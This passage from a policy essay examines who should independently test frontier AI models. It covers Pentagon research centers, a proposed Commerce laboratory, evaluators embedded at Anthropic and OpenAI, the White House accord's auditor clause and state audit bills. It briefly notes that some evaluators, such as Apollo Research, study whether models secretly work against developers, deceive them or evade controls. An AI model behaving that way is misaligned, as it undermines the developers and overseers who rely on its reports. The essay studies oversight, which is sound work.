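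FAS describes a prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Neither the prototype nor the full laboratory would need to train a frontier model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because the staff would test models that commercial labs had already built.

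Recent centers took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. Before creating a new one, Commerce would have to show that no existing source could do the work. That may be hard to argue if the Pentagon assigns the same kind of testing to its own centers. FAS answers that centers such as the Software Engineering Institute concentrate on defense and do not evaluate frontier models comprehensively.

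A Commerce sponsor would have less reason than the Pentagon to want a model approved for military use. But Commerce also promotes American exports, and FAS lists support for AI exports among the laboratory's purposes. If the laboratory's staff found that an American model leaked private data, a foreign buyer might choose a Chinese one. The laboratory would be better placed to judge a targeting model for the Air Force than a product Commerce was promoting abroad.

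### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had begun doing so by December, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, on October 15. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

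These terms apply only to METR, which has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators at the middle level see less but have similar rights to publish. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is at the lowest level.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge:

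- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in one large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed.
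- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The limit on publishing what employees say may be the most damaging, because employees could describe problems that no document records. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

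Employees may also be afraid to talk to assessors. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even so, an employee who followed the dispute might well decide to tell an assessor as little as possible.

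Both companies still choose their evaluators, and either could end its arrangement. Anthropic's agreement with METR is much stronger on access and publication than on who chooses the evaluator. It has barely been tested, and a better test will come when METR wants to publish something that could cost Anthropic a large sale.

These evaluators also study different questions from the Pentagon's. They look at whether models deceive their developers, evade controls or help people make weapons, but an officer choosing a model to summarize intelligence reports needs to know how often it leaves out a crucial fact. Outside evaluators also have the deepest access at Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon has banned from its systems.

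### The auditor in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside assessment, and a board committee that receives the reports. For the outside assessment, the companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

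The accord does not define "independent." The government has appointed no common auditor, and there is no single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could hire a nonprofit and give it full access to its systems while another hired the firm that had designed its controls, and both would have kept the promise. Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' own work. She runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from a larger market for accredited ones, but her account of the gap is accurate.

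The auditor also checks only whether the company's controls work, so a lab could pass with excellent controls and a model that reads radar images badly. The accord creates no regulatory requirement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so nobody could punish a company for hiring a friendly auditor. The signatories did write that turning the steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. A federal task force announced on October 4 has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so its report is due in early February 2027.

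The table compares the federal and company arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who controls the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC tests under the order | The Pentagon | The sponsor receives it, classified | Proposal |
| National AI laboratory | Commerce | Researchers could publish scientific work | Proposal |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Operating since October |
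| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Varies, with redactions and other limits | Agreements signed in November |
| Auditor under the accord | Each company | A committee of the company's board receives it | Voluntary commitment |

### Audits required by law

A law could fix the accord's main weaknesses by defining independence and punishing breaches. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the basis for a federal measure. Its minimum requirements include a yearly audit by an independent third party to check whether a large developer follows its safety rules, though the developer would still hire the auditor. OpenAI would also have CAISI certify the organizations that carry out a separate set of technical assessments, which would at least limit whom a lab could hire for them.

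SB 813 is one of two California bills that address the assessors' own qualifications. As introduced in 2025, it would have the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general could withdraw the designation if a body lost its independence from the industry. Certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries caused by the model. This gives developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have to watch the certifiers closely.

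AB 1405, a more modest bill from 2025, would have AI auditors enroll in a public state register and would let people report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. The bill set January 1, 2027 as the register's opening date. The register would help a buyer find out whether an auditor had a history of complaints, but not whether the auditor was good at testing models.

Some draft bills in Congress would also rely on private assessors. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, describes two main ways to require testing, through CAISI or through licensed private auditors like those in the draft FRONTIER and Great American AI Acts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. That seems right for defense, because a private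 assessor with five possible clients could hardly afford to lose one, and the Pentagon would need testers with security clearances anyway.

These measures concern public safety, and a state cannot make the Pentagon use its auditors. But the Pentagon could adopt the measures' definitions of independence in its own contracts without waiting for Congress.

### Objections to relying on outside assessors

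#### The assessor depends on the customer

An FFRDC tester would depend on an agency that may badly want the model. If the Air Force has announced that a new AI system will be ready by spring, a center that finds the system unreliable will disappoint its own funder. The Institute for Defense Analyses was under similar pressure when the Pentagon needed its F-22 study to support a decision already made. One of Liu's four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing, is even closer to the decision. Its sponsor, the NSA, would help write the tests, fund the tester and rule on the result.

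Liu concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" but replies that a written test record from outside the deciding office is better than no outside record. This is a good argument, because an official who ignores a bad result must then do so despite written evidence. But the record helps little if the center softens the result before reporting it.

Some inexpensive additions would help. The Pentagon could avoid using a center that the deciding agency sponsors. Officials could set the passing score before testing begins, so nobody could lower it afterward. The center could send its report to the inspector general and the defense committees on the same day it went to the sponsor. For the most important purchases, CAISI or a Commerce laboratory could repeat part of the test. Two testers with different sponsors are less likely to skew their results in the same direction, although the same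 president directs both the Pentagon and Commerce.

#### The assessor needs the lab's help

An assessor without access can test only what the lab chooses to provide. Under Executive Order 14409, a lab can decline to take part in the testing. Liu thinks labs currently have little reason to join, because they can neither examine the classified tests nor check that the government applies them equally to every company. Testing by an FFRDC might reassure them about equal treatment, but they still could not see the tests.

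As a buyer, the Pentagon has more power than the order gives it. It could refuse to use any model that an approved assessor had not tested. OpenAI recommends a similar rule for all federal agencies, so at least one lab has publicly accepted the idea. Labs have also given CAISI unreleased models without a legal duty to do so. A center could run many tests on models already running on classified networks without asking the lab for anything.

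For questions that only the lab's engineers can answer, a contract could require written replies within, say, five working days and protect the engineers from dismissal for answering honestly. If the lab refused or stalled, the assessor should report the question as unanswered, and the Pentagon should treat that as a failure. Otherwise a lab could get a better result by hiding a defect than by explaining it.

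Outside evaluations can also delay a model's use. OpenAI proposes that every highly capable model undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement would be limited by CAISI's capacity. A buyer can instead wait for the result before using a model. The military may then have to use an older model for a month or two, which would matter in a war but probably not for most office work.

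#### A test does not govern use

An assessor can establish that a model correctly identifies 97 percent of tanks in clear weather. That result does not settle whether the military should let the model choose targets, and a test report would not stop a commander from using the model in fog. Outside assessors therefore cannot replace the restrictions that Anthropic fought over. They protect the quality of the model's evaluation but do not affect the lab's freedom to refuse work.

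The gap between test and use is partly fixable. The assessor could list the tested uses in its report, and the Pentagon could require a new test before anyone used the model for something else. A commander who went beyond the list in an emergency would have to record the reason. The assessor should also test the complete system, because a model that is reliable alone may fail when it passes its answers to other software. De Mooy similarly criticizes reviewing one model at a time, since some risks come from groups of AI agents working together.

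Elected officials and, within the limits of its contract, the lab must still decide whether a tested and reliable use is also right. An assessor who refused to approve accurate systems because of their purpose would soon lose the Pentagon's trust. But an assessor's report can inform the decision. Congress and the public can debate whether it is acceptable for a model to misidentify one in every 200 civilian trucks as a military vehicle, but only if someone has measured the error rate and is free to report it.
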